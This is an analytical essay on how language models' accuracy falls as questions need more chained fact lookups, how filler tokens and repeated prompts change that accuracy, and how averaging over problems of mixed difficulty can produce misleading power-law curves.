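If every question had p = 0.775, Gemini 3 Pro would score 60% on two-hop questions and 46% (0.60^1.5) on three-hop questions. If it always succeeded on 60% of questions and always failed on the rest, it would score 60% on both. Any other mixture with the same two-hop score gives a three-hop score between 46% and 60%. Variation in p between questions therefore makes accuracy fall more slowly, and the observed three-hop score of 34% is too low for any mixture.

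Opus 4 also falls short of its minimum, and both models still fall short without the filler tokens. GPT-4 satisfies the inequality, but its scores are low enough that guessing could account for much of them.

The failure is clearer on four-hop questions, where by the same argument Gemini 3 Pro should score at least 0.60² = 36%, but every model in the experiment scored at or near chance. Assuming that models also lose a fixed share of answers to something unrelated to hops, such as misreading the question, doesn't help. The line on the log plot could then start below 100% at zero hops, but the line through Gemini's two scores starts at 187%.

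Gemini's scores have an extra uncertainty because Google does not let users turn off the model's reasoning. To work around this, the experimenter started the model's reply for it and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning could still have gone unreported, but the experimenter put the chance of a serious overestimate at a little under 10%. The model's near-chance scores on four hops also suggest that it was not doing unreported reasoning.

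### Why a third hop might cost more than a second

Hops may have to share a fixed number of layers. When a transformer answers immediately, it has to find the first fact before it can use that fact to find the second. Balesni and colleagues argue that the second fact must therefore be available in a later layer than the first. If facts were spread evenly and at random through the layers, two would be in the right order half the time, three one time in six (17%) and four one time in 24 (4%). These rates would be ceilings on accuracy, and they fall faster than any curve of the form pⁿ.

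Gemini 3 Pro's scores on two and three hops are above those ceilings, but a network may store some facts in several places. More seriously, layer order alone wasn't enough in Balesni and colleagues' experiments. They made one model learn the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in higher ones, and it still couldn't combine them.

Experiments on small models support some kind of layer limit. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues) trained models from scratch on chains of two, three and four hops. The number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, and the amount of training data needed grew exponentially with it. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) also treats the number of layers as the main limit on reasoning that the model doesn't write out. However, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes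 earlier work that found no evidence of later layers combining partial results in multi-hop questions.

Accuracy over n hops can also fall as pⁿ, where p is the accuracy of a single hop. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports results from small transformers that fit this pattern, including an accuracy of 0.991 at four hops. But when accuracy is this close to 100%, pⁿ is almost the same as 1 − n(1 − p), so errors that add rather than compound would fit about as well.

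The third hop may instead be a harder lookup. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) tested models after excluding questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined facts successfully 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. If the kind of intermediate answer matters this much, a single p for all hops is unrealistic.

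Longer questions also use different templates. For instance, a question that ends with a prizewinner's birthday needs a lookup that many two-hop questions don't. Changing the templates can shift scores a lot even with the same number of hops. On a two-hop set limited to better-known facts about states and elements, Opus 4 scored 52% instead of 31%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 53% instead of 60%. The 21-point change for Opus 4 is twice the gap between its three-hop score and the minimum in the table, so different templates could explain that gap even if hops don't compete.

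The experimenter also gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the relevant facts, so that it only had to match entries from one table to the next. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model was perfect on two and three hops and above 75% on four. Chaining by itself therefore does not seem to be the obstacle at three hops, and the model's difficulty with the original questions involves recalling facts from its weights partway through a chain.

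### Lookups that do not wait for each other

Questions that add up separate facts are a partial control, because they need several lookups but none depends on another. An example with two lookups is "What is the age at which Rosalind Franklin died plus the number of crusades to the Holy Land?" Gemini 3 Pro answered 89% of these two-fact sums correctly, compared with 60% of two-hop questions. Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% of the sums correctly and less than 31% of the two-hop questions. Models generally did better on sums of N facts than on chains of N hops, although the experimenter had expected a larger difference.

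The control is only partial because sums need arithmetic and the second lookup in a chain is usually of a different kind. A variation on the sums comes closer to isolating dependence. The model must name the element whose atomic number equals the sum of two facts, which adds one lookup that can't start until the sum is ready.

| Language model | Sum of two facts | Element with that atomic number |
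|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.0% | 36.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 85.7% | 7.3% |

Opus 4.5 would have scored about 85% if the final lookup were independent of the other steps and as reliable as its single lookups. The second set left out facts about atomic numbers, but sums with and without atomic numbers were about equally hard. A fall from 85.7% to 7.3% is hard to reconcile with the independent-step model.

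This result could reflect a shortage of layers, because the extra lookup has to come last. The network might also represent the sum well enough to write its digits, but not in a form that can retrieve an element's name. Yang and colleagues' low scores on questions involving years would fit that second explanation too. If it is right, adding layers might not help much.

### Removing hops from one question

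Newer models can handle longer chains. Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts that required immediate answers. Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol two or three.

One set of prompts removes hops from the same question. The full version starts from Albert Einstein's birth city, then moves to the longest river through it, the capital farthest downstream on that river, and the inventor that capital's airport is named after. The answer is the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Shorter versions give the intermediate places.

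| Starting point | Astra | Sol | Attempts by each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The final steps and the answer are the same each time, so differences between templates matter much less here. Having to find Belgrade from the Danube multiplied Astra's accuracy by 0.70, and having to find the Danube from Ulm multiplied it by about 0.89. With 50 attempts each, the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance. Having to work out that Einstein was born in Ulm caused a much larger drop, multiplying accuracy by about 0.32.

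Under the independent-step model, Astra would have a 0.32 probability of recalling Einstein's birthplace, which is hardly believable for such a well-known fact. More likely, the extra hop at the beginning made the later ones less reliable, as it would if the hops had to share a limited number of layers. But this is only one question, which Subramani selected as instructive, and the full version had only 20 attempts.

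Astra's design may also be relevant. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concern about its use of looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers more than once. Subramani suggests that this gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. The order of the facts would then no longer be a problem, since a fact missed on one pass would be available on the next. But Raschka, who has written an explainer on the technique, cautions that the reports may have misdescribed Astra's design. He adds that a larger ordinary model could also do more of its computation before writing anything. The comparison with Sol can't distinguish between these possibilities.

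*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that on another set of 1,000 n-hop lookups, Astra scored 100%, with no errors even at ten hops, and the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 63%. A perfect score puts p close to 1 for that task but doesn't show what would eventually limit the model. Astra failed most attempts at the much shorter Einstein chain, so a limit stated in hops applies only to the kind of question used to measure it.

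### Curves that come from the scoring rule

A curve that looks like pⁿ can also arise from how the experimenter marks the answers. When Gemini 3 Pro had to add six facts, its answer was within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, even though the median total was about 288. Marking only exact totals as correct hides how close many of these answers were.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this effect to explain why some abilities seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. They assumed that the average error on each token falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability p of getting a token right rises smoothly. If an answer has k tokens and scores a point only when all of them are correct, then

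accuracy ≈ pᵏ

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ k(1 − p)

For a five-token answer, raising the probability p of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9 raises whole-answer accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%. The expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Both scores measure the same improvement in the model, but it looks sudden only when measured by whole-answer accuracy.

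Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, while the number of token errors rose roughly in proportion to length. They acknowledge that token errors aren't independent. The exponent is the number of tokens in the answer, so someone who saw only the geometric fall could mistake it for evidence of separate reasoning steps.

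Later papers have questioned the alternative scores. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that answering 2724 instead of 9724 counts as one wrong token, even though the answer is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities, with lower scores being better. On four-option questions, a model that always gives full confidence to the same option averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second model scores better, although neither uses any information from the questions. The paper also argues that some sudden improvements remain under continuous scores, so a smoother score does not prove that the underlying change was smooth.

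In hop experiments, answer length may vary with the number of hops and bias the results. A state motto takes more tokens than an element's name, so a question set with more mottos will look harder under exact marking. The Einstein question avoids this problem because its answer is the same in every version.

Accuracies can also multiply because a task really does require several abilities at once. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained an image generator on simple shapes and asked for a combination missing from its training data, a small blue triangle. They used separate classifiers to check shape, size and colour, and multiplied the three probabilities to get the overall accuracy. The model learned shape and size early but could not reliably change the colour until late in training, when overall accuracy jumped. An additive score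 rose smoothly, so the delay in learning colour was not visible in it.

Okawa and colleagues explain the jump with a calculation. If each of n abilities has probability p of being learned at each training step, the chance of having learned all of them after t steps is (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ. With p = 0.05, the chance of having learned a single ability after 20 steps is 64%, but the chance of having learned all three of a set of three is only 26%. After 60 steps, the chances are 95% and 87%.

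Okawa and colleagues defined the image generator's accuracy as a product, so its multiplicative form was partly built in. Their evidence that colour was the bottleneck came from the separate classifiers. The product alone would have looked the same if the model had learned shape late and colour early.

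## What does giving a model more room to compute reveal about its limit?

Adding filler tokens is more like raising a reactant's concentration than adding a hop is, because a hop changes the question, while filler tokens only give the model more positions at which to compute before it answers. Experimenters can also repeat the question, which adds positions that contain useful information. If accuracy rises, a shortage of positions may have been limiting the model, and once accuracy stops rising, something else is probably the limit.

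### What extra positions can and cannot add

A transformer runs all its layers at every token position, even one that holds only a dot. If the dot comes after the question, the model can use that position to process the question and store a result in its activations, which attention makes available at the position that produces the answer. A comment on Redwood Research's blog points out that filler before the question shouldn't help in this way, because attention reaches only earlier positions.

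Adding filler tokens, such as dots, gives a model more positions but not more layers. At layer 20, a position reads what other positions held after layer 19, so a result moves up a layer each time it passes between positions. Filler therefore doesn't relax the limit that the number of layers sets on step-by-step work. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* argues that this makes filler weaker than written reasoning. Filler lets a model do more computation in parallel, while written reasoning feeds the model's output back in at the bottom layer for a new pass.

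Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, built a task suited to parallel computation. A small four-layer transformer receives a list of items made of digits and must decide whether any three sum to zero modulo 10 in every digit position. One solution assigns each pair of items to its own filler dot. At each dot, one layer adds the pair and the next checks for a matching third item. The final position then checks whether there was a match at any dot. The transformer reached 100% accuracy with filler dots but failed without them, even with five times as many training steps.

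The training data had to include examples with the pair sums written out, and more natural step-by-step examples weren't enough. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought existing language models were unlikely to benefit from filler. This agreed with experiments from 2023, in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler. GPT-4 did gain about 10 percentage points on school word problems, but it showed no clear trend on three other kinds of maths problem. Shaier (2024) found in *Asking Again and Again* that repeating the question neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering datasets.

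### Orders for repeated questions

Newer models do benefit from more room to compute. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested up to 21 models on two sets of problems. One set had 3,000 generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations each, although some runs used only 600. The other had 907 mostly easy competition problems. The prompt gave ten worked examples and told the model to answer immediately with just a number. The problem then appeared 1 to 40 times, or once followed by filler that counted up from 1.

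The table shows Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on the arithmetic set, with the order calculated between each row and the one above.

| Copies of the problem | Accuracy | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.2% | |
| 2 | 55.1% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 58.5% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 59.9% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 60.4% | 0.01 |
| 20 | 59.8% | −0.01 |
| 40 | 59.9% | 0.00 |

For example, going from one copy to two raises log accuracy by ln(55.1/46.2) = 0.176 and the log of the number of copies by ln 2 = 0.693, so the order is 0.176/0.693 = 0.25.

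This looks like saturation. At first, accuracy depends on whatever the copies supply, but after about five copies it no longer does. The plateau is at 60%, so the upper bound of 100% can't be the cause. The curve doesn't show what limits the model there. It could be the number of layers, the accuracy of individual multiplications, or a group of expressions that the model can't solve with any number of copies.

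The resemblance to an enzyme is loose. A Michaelis–Menten curve through the first two scores would have an order of about 0.06 between five and ten copies, but the measured order is 0.01. Nothing in a transformer corresponds to a fixed stock of enzyme, so there was no particular reason to expect the formula to fit.

Filler gave Opus 4.5 a similar gain, but a reaction order describes it poorly. Accuracy rose from 46.8% with no filler to 56.5% when the filler counted to 30, and to 58.7% when it counted to 100. The order between 30 and 100 is 0.03. Most of the improvement came between no filler and 30, where the order is undefined because the starting amount is zero.

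### Two reasons for a flat curve

An order depends on elasticities as well as control coefficients, so an order near zero could mean either that positions don't limit the model or that the model can't use extra ones. Chemists can usually rule out the second possibility because of mass action, but nothing rules it out for a language model.

GPT-4 got 10.5% of the arithmetic right with one copy of each problem, 10.8% with ten copies and 10.3% with filler. It probably hadn't learned to use the extra positions, since a model with such low scores seems unlikely to have already had all the room it could use. Greenblatt found the first measurable benefit in Opus 3. On the competition problems, repeats seemed to start helping fairly abruptly once models reached a certain ability. Above that level, the benefit was roughly constant, equivalent to solving problems that take people about 1.3 times as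 long.

At the other extreme, a model may have no room to improve. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scores 99.8% on the same kind of arithmetic without filler and 99.9% with it. GPT-5.5's order is therefore close to zero, as GPT-4's is, but for the opposite reason.

### Filler that does more than add room

In the isolation method, a chemist tries to change one concentration and nothing else. Several results suggest that filler and repeats change more than just the number of positions.

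Too much filler lowers accuracy. Opus 4.5's arithmetic score fell back to 55.5% when the filler counted to 1,000. Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell from 53.2% to 31.8% when the filler counted only to 100, although ten copies of the problem raised its score to 68.3%. On the competition problems, filler raised Gemini's score from 46.1% to 53.3%. A shortage of positions can't explain why filler would help on one set and hurt on the other. If replies that contained reasoning were marked wrong, as in the hop experiment, filler could also have changed Gemini's score by changing how often it reasoned in its replies.

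Filler can also disrupt the format of a model's answer. Baherwani and colleagues tested 17 kinds of filler, including number sequences, lists of animals and repeated punctuation. The open model Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on four-digit multiplication with no filler and 92.1% with Fibonacci numbers. With animal names, the model scored close to zero because it abandoned the short answer format and wrote very long replies. Someone who recorded only accuracy could mistake this change in format for a near-total loss of the ability to multiply.

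An experiment can also overstate the benefit of filler. In the same experiments, Opus 4.6's arithmetic score appeared to rise from 61.7% to 91.7% with filler. But when asked to produce filler, the model wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its replies, and Baherwani and colleagues discarded those replies. The remaining problems may have been the easier ones. They could prevent Opus 4.5 from writing out reasoning by starting its answer for it. It scored 57.0% that way, compared with 67.4% when they let it reason and discarded the replies that contained reasoning.

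Repeating the question may partly substitute for worked examples. On the two-fact sums described earlier, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% with a single copy of the question and no worked examples. Five copies raised this to 84.7%, almost the same as the 85.7% it scored with five copies and ten worked examples. Worked examples don't contain the facts needed for a new question, but they show what kind of answer the experimenter wants, and repeating the question might also make that clearer. This can't fully explain the arithmetic results, because those prompts already had ten worked examples.

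Greenblatt tested a simpler version of this explanation, in which the prompt's wording raises the score by implying that the answer will be correct. On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% without filler and 51.1% with it. It scored only 45.8% when the prompt mentioned filler but didn't include any, and 50.4% when the prompt included filler without explaining it. For this model, the gain came from the tokens themselves, and dots or meaningless Latin worked about as well as numbers.

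### Explanations that compete with extra computation

Repeating a question can help a model in a way that filler can't, because the model first processes the early words without access to the later ones. When it reads a second copy, it can process every word with access to the whole of the first. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) compared single and repeated prompts on 70 combinations of model and test. Repetition was significantly better in 47 and significantly worse in none. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help.

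Leviathan and colleagues' most striking result came from a task in which the model reads 50 names and then has to give the 25th. Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. The question comes after the list, so the repeat lets the model process the names again with the question already in context. Unlike Greenblatt, they did not require an answer in the first tokens, and they tested older models. Even so, a gain from repeats is weak evidence that a model had too few positions. In Greenblatt's tests, GPT-5.2 improved from 25.0% to 33.3% on arithmetic with repeats but only to 26.2% with filler, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

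Meaningless tokens might also help without adding any computation about the question. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, put long rows of slashes before maths questions. Computation at the slash positions couldn't use the question, yet all six models improved, usually by a few points. Shi and colleagues trace this to the first layer, where the slashes take a little attention away from the real words, leaving fewer activations near zero. Directly pushing near-zero activations away from zero, without adding any tokens, gave a similar improvement.

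This probably isn't what helped Opus 4.5. Baherwani and colleagues measured its multiplication accuracy as 71.8% without filler, 73.4% with filler before the question and 80.7% with filler after it. We would expect this pattern if the model uses the extra tokens to work on the question, since it can only do that after reading it.

In another model, the open Qwen3-235B, counting tokens raised accuracy on multiplication without worked examples from 57.3% to 60.9%. But when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, accuracy hardly changed, at 60.7%. Filler positions without access to the question can't help compute the answer, so this small gain must have another cause. The same increase in accuracy can therefore arise in at least two ways, which can't be told apart without looking inside the model.

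If the extra positions do work on the question, they might divide it up, with each handling a different part. Or each could attempt the whole problem unreliably, after which the model settles on the most common result. A reader of Redwood Research's blog suggested the second possibility to explain why repeats help with chained facts, which seem hard to split up.

If the model is voting, extra attempts should have a distinctive effect, making it more reliable on questions where the right answer is more common than any single wrong one and less reliable where a particular wrong answer is the most common. An experimenter could test this by asking each question many times, with and without filler. The average scores in the table can't show this effect, because improvements on some questions would hide losses on others.

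### What the filler positions contain

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined the activations of two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on tasks with known intermediate results. Filler helped DeepSeek V3 on all of these tasks, though it hadn't measurably improved the model's performance on Greenblatt's arithmetic.

| Task for DeepSeek V3 | Without filler | With filler |
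|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | 54% | 72% |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% | 24% |
| Give a letter of a recalled name | 61% | 70% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% | 61% |

Brauer and colleagues read the intermediate results with the logit lens. It takes the activations from a middle layer and applies the calculation that normally turns the last layer's activations into token probabilities. If a dot's activations strongly favour the token "74", the model may be representing the number 74 at that dot.

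One question was to add the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). On questions like this, the first number was strongest at the first few dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were still there but the sum was missing.

This is much more specific than a curve of accuracy against filler. It suggests the model usually failed at the addition rather than at recalling the facts. If filler mainly made the facts easier to recall, that would also explain why it helped so little on this task. But the logit lens can read only results stored in a form close to output tokens, so it might miss a sum the model represented differently.

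Finding a number at a dot doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Brauer and colleagues tested this directly. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied only the stored filler states from one question into the other. The answer to the question the states came from typically rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer.

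Another experiment tested whether particular dots held particular facts. With 50 dots and two recalled facts, the logit lens often found the first fact at 12 positions. Copying only those 12 had 93% of the effect of copying all the filler, while copying the other positions had little effect. This fits the idea that different positions handle different parts of the problem better than the idea that the model produces several complete solutions and takes a vote. But many positions held the same fact, so the model could still be averaging over several unreliable attempts to recall it.

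On the chain of equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers with and without filler, but filler spread them over many positions instead of one. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler seems to give the usual computation more space without turning it into a longer series of steps. This comparison covers only one task, however, and relies on the general pattern in a chart.

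### Changing two inputs at once

Varying filler and hops together might show which internal step filler helps, which varying filler alone can't do. Psychologists have long used this strategy to study mental processing. Early researchers relied on subtraction, which Hermann von Helmholtz used in 1850 to measure the speed of nerve impulses, according to *Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing* (2004). Donders later applied it to mental tasks. He compared one task with another that needed an extra stage, and took the difference in time as the length of that stage. This assumes that the extra stage leaves the others unchanged. Measuring the effect of an added hop relies on the same assumption, which the results on three-hop questions put in doubt.

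In *The discovery of processing stages*, Sternberg (1969) proposed a way to study stages without adding or removing any. The experimenter changes two features of a task, called factors, and checks whether their effects on reaction time add up. Suppose people have to name the colour in which a word is printed. A pale colour slows them by 50 milliseconds, and a word that names a different colour slows them by 100 milliseconds. If the two factors affect separate, successive stages, together they should slow people by 150 milliseconds. If the delay is 200 milliseconds instead, the factors probably affect at least one stage in common.

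Accuracy needs a different rule because the success rates of independent stages multiply. Factors that act on separate stages should each multiply accuracy by a separate amount, so their effects add only on a log scale. Sternberg later discussed a multiplicative rule of this kind for the proportion of trials on which people fail to respond.

Neither result of the test is conclusive. When processes run at the same time, factors can interact even though they affect different processes. For example, a response might have to wait for two simultaneous processes that take 300 and 200 milliseconds. Slowing the first by 100 milliseconds delays the response by 100. Slowing the second by 150 delays the response by only 50, because the second process then takes 350. Doing both delays the response by 100, less than the 150 that the separate delays add up to, because the first process still finishes last,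 at 400. *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method* (Schweickert, 1978) extended Sternberg's method to such cases and showed that the pattern of interactions can partly reveal the order of the processes.

Effects can also add up without separate stages. In James McClelland's cascade model, each process continuously passes partial results to the next, so no process has to finish before another begins. Roberts and Sternberg examine a version of this model as one alternative explanation for additive effects. Transformers are a little like this, because each layer adds to a running set of activations and later layers can work with partial results.

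An even more basic problem is that working on two items in turn can look the same as working on both at once. Suppose one system processes two items in parallel, each taking a random time that averages 100 milliseconds, and an unfinished item's chance of finishing in the next instant never changes. The first item finishes after 50 milliseconds on average, and the other needs another 100 on average. A second system picks one item at random, spends an average of 50 milliseconds on it, and then spends an average of 100 on the other. If its times vary in the same random way, the two systems produce exactly the same distribution of finishing times.

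Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, argued that researchers can and should distinguish serial from parallel systems despite their resemblance. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, still described them as "shockingly hard to tell apart". They add that experimenters also have to consider when processing stops, whether the processes affect each other, and how the system responds to a heavier load. For a language model, even a clean result from two inputs would therefore narrow the possible mechanisms without identifying a single one.

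### Filler and hops together

The experiment on chained facts included both inputs. The filler counted to 300.

| Language model | Hops | Without filler | With filler | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 46% | 60% | 1.30-fold |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 18% | 34% | 1.89-fold |
| Opus 4 | 2 | 17% | 31% | 1.82-fold |
| Opus 4 | 3 | 5% | 7% | 1.40-fold |

If filler helps only with something every question needs once, such as understanding the format, it should raise accuracy by the same factor on two-hop and three-hop questions. If it helps equally with each hop, it should multiply the success rate of each hop by some factor g, and so multiply accuracy by g² on two-hop questions and g³ on three-hop questions. For Gemini 3 Pro, g² = 1.30, so g = 1.14 and g³ = 1.49. For Opus 4, the same calculation gives g = 1.35 and g³ = 2.46.

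Neither model matches either prediction. Gemini 3 Pro gained more on three hops than it would if filler helped every hop equally, and Opus 4 gained less than it would if filler helped only with the format. Taken at face value, these results mean that the third hop was where filler helped Gemini most and Opus 4 least.

Opus 4's result could easily come from guessing, since its 5% on three hops without filler is close to what guessing alone could score. If guessing accounts for 4 points of every score, filler raises the remaining accuracy from 13 to 27 points on two hops (2.08-fold) and from 1 to 3 points on three hops (3-fold). If filler helped each hop equally, the three-hop gain would be 2.08^1.5, which is also about 3. The correction for guessing therefore removes the apparent conflict, but it is too small to check from these scores.

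Chance also makes the measured gain uncertain. If each condition had 300 questions, an invented but plausible number, 5% and 7% would be 15 and 21 correct answers. The true gain could then be anywhere from about 0.7-fold to 2.7-fold, which includes both predictions.

Gemini's scores are far enough above guessing that this correction would only increase its gain on three hops. But with 300 questions per condition, the difference between 1.89 and 1.49 would be only about 1.3 standard errors. Reaching two standard errors would take roughly 750 questions per condition if the four scores were independent, and fewer if the same questions appeared with and without filler. A constant gain of 1.30 fits less well because it is about 2.2 standard errors from the result.

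Part of Gemini's gain may be unrelated to hops, because filler could have raised its scores by making more replies valid. Without filler, Gemini often gave invalid replies to the related questions that ask for an element's name, and the same may have happened here.

Whether filler and hops interact depends on how the gains are measured. Filler raised Gemini's score by 14 percentage points on two hops and 16 on three, so there is almost no interaction on that scale. The interaction appears only when the gains are expressed as ratios. Ratios are the right choice if the hops succeed or fail independently, but Gemini's three-hop scores were already evidence against independence. Sternberg didn't have to choose a scale, because the durations of successive stages add up.

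Even a reliable extra gain on three-hop questions wouldn't show that the limit was positions rather than layers. Filler adds no layers, but it might let a model try to recall the first fact at several positions and so succeed in a lower layer, which would leave more layers for the remaining hops. A more informative experiment would remove hops from a single question, as Subramani did with Einstein's birthplace, and vary the amount of filler for each number of hops. It would need many such questions, all with scores well above guessing and well below 100%.

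## Can a curve averaged over many tasks show what happens within one task?

Nearly every language-model score so far has been an average over many questions. In the hop experiments, differences in difficulty between questions could only make accuracy fall more slowly, so they couldn't explain a fall that was too fast. These differences are more misleading when the experimenter varies the number of attempts or the length of the task, because they can give the average curve an order that no single task has.

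### A power law that no problem follows

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and one success is enough. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls exponentially with n. Now take a set of problems in which p is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

| Attempts | Failure rate, p = 0.1 | Failure rate, p = 0.01 | Average over all p |
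|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 0.10% |

Doubling the number of attempts from 100 to 200 roughly halves the average failure rate, which suggests an order of −1 in attempts. No individual problem in the set behaves this way. For the problem with p = 0.1, the slope of log failure against log attempts is −1.1 at ten attempts and −10.5 at 100, and keeps getting steeper.

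The average falls slowly because hard problems account for a growing share of it. After n attempts, most of the remaining failures are on problems with p below 1/n, which make up 1/n of the set.

Other mixtures of problems give other exponents, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows in a short derivation. Suppose the density of problems near p = 0 is C p^(b−1). When n is large, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and substituting z = np gives

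average failure ≈ ∫ e^(−np) C p^(b−1) dp = C n^(−b) ∫ e^(−z) z^(b−1) dz

The last integral doesn't depend on n, so the average failure rate falls as n^(−b). The uniform mixture has b = 1, and a smaller b means more problems are extremely hard. If extremely hard problems are rare enough, the average failure rate falls faster than any power of n, according to *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026).

Power laws of this kind appear in real data. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,000 attempts at each of 128 competition problems from the MATH test. The models were from Pythia, a family of small open language models. The paper measured performance by the negative logarithm of the success rate, which nearly equals the failure rate when success is high. As the number of attempts n grew, this measure fell exponentially on each problem,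 but for the average success rate it followed a power law, a × n^(−b). The exponent b was 0.194 for the smallest model and 0.370 for the largest, so halving the measure takes about 36 times as many attempts with the smallest model and 6.5 times as many with the largest.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a density of single-attempt success rates p proportional to p^(b−1) near zero produces a power law with exponent b, and that under mild conditions only such a density does. The theorem applies when the number of attempts n is very large, and the smallest model was far from that limit, since its fitted curve reaches only 26% success after 10,000 attempts. But estimates of b from the distribution of single-attempt success rates were close to those from fitting the curve directly, which supports the explanation.

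The exponent therefore depends on both the model and the test. All the Pythia models faced the same problems, so the differences between their exponents come from the models, but a different choice of problems could change every exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that test designers help produce power laws by choosing problems with a wide spread of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results with a neat pattern.

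### More problems or more attempts?

Measuring the spread of difficulty with n attempts per problem is not enough to reliably predict the average curve beyond n attempts, even if the curve depends on that spread. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that even with an unlimited supply of problems, n attempts at each determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, where p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt. Sets of problems with the same averages can have very different failure rates after more than n attempts.

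In one set of problems, p, the model's chance of solving a problem on a single attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In another, half the problems have p = 0.21 and half have p = 0.79. With three attempts per problem, both sets give the same result (apart from rounding), with a quarter of the problems solved zero times, a quarter once, a quarter twice and a quarter three times. After 20 attempts, an average of 4.8% of problems remain unsolved in the first set and 0.4% in the second. The first set's failure rate follows the power law, while the second's eventually decays exponentially. Singh and Singh construct a similar pair that is indistinguishable with 64 attempts per problem.

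They also estimated how much this matters in practice, using published data with 10,000 attempts per problem for four combinations of model and test. With only 16 attempts per problem, the failure rate after 1,000 attempts would have been uncertain by a factor of 1.5 to more than 2,600, even without sampling noise. With 64 attempts, the uncertainty for the two MATH combinations would have been about 3%. Forecasts from fewer attempts can still be accurate, but they depend on an assumed shape for the distribution of difficulty.

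### First-order reactions that look second-order

Chemists face the same problem when a sample contains molecules that react at different rates. *Impact of Conformational Substates and Energy Landscapes on Understanding Hemoglobin Kinetics* describes a classic experiment from 1975. Robert Austin, Hans Frauenfelder and colleagues used light to detach carbon monoxide from myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, and watched it reattach at temperatures between 40 and 160 K. At the lowest temperatures, the results fitted a very broad range of rates instead of a single one. The explanation was that the cold had trapped the myoglobin molecules in slightly different shapes, each with its own rate.

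A spread of rates can also produce a false reaction order. Refineries use hydrogen to remove sulfur from fuel, which contains many sulfur compounds. *Insights into the intrinsic kinetics for efficient hydrodesulfurization of 4,6-dimethyldibenzothiophene* (Qi, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) models the removal of one of these compounds as first order. For whole distillates, *Changes in apparent reaction order and activation energy* reports orders of 1.70 to 1.98.

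Averaging alone could produce an order that high. Suppose each compound decays as e^(−λt), and the rate constants λ follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, whose density is h e^(−hλ). The share of sulfur left after time t is

∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) h e^(−hλ) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

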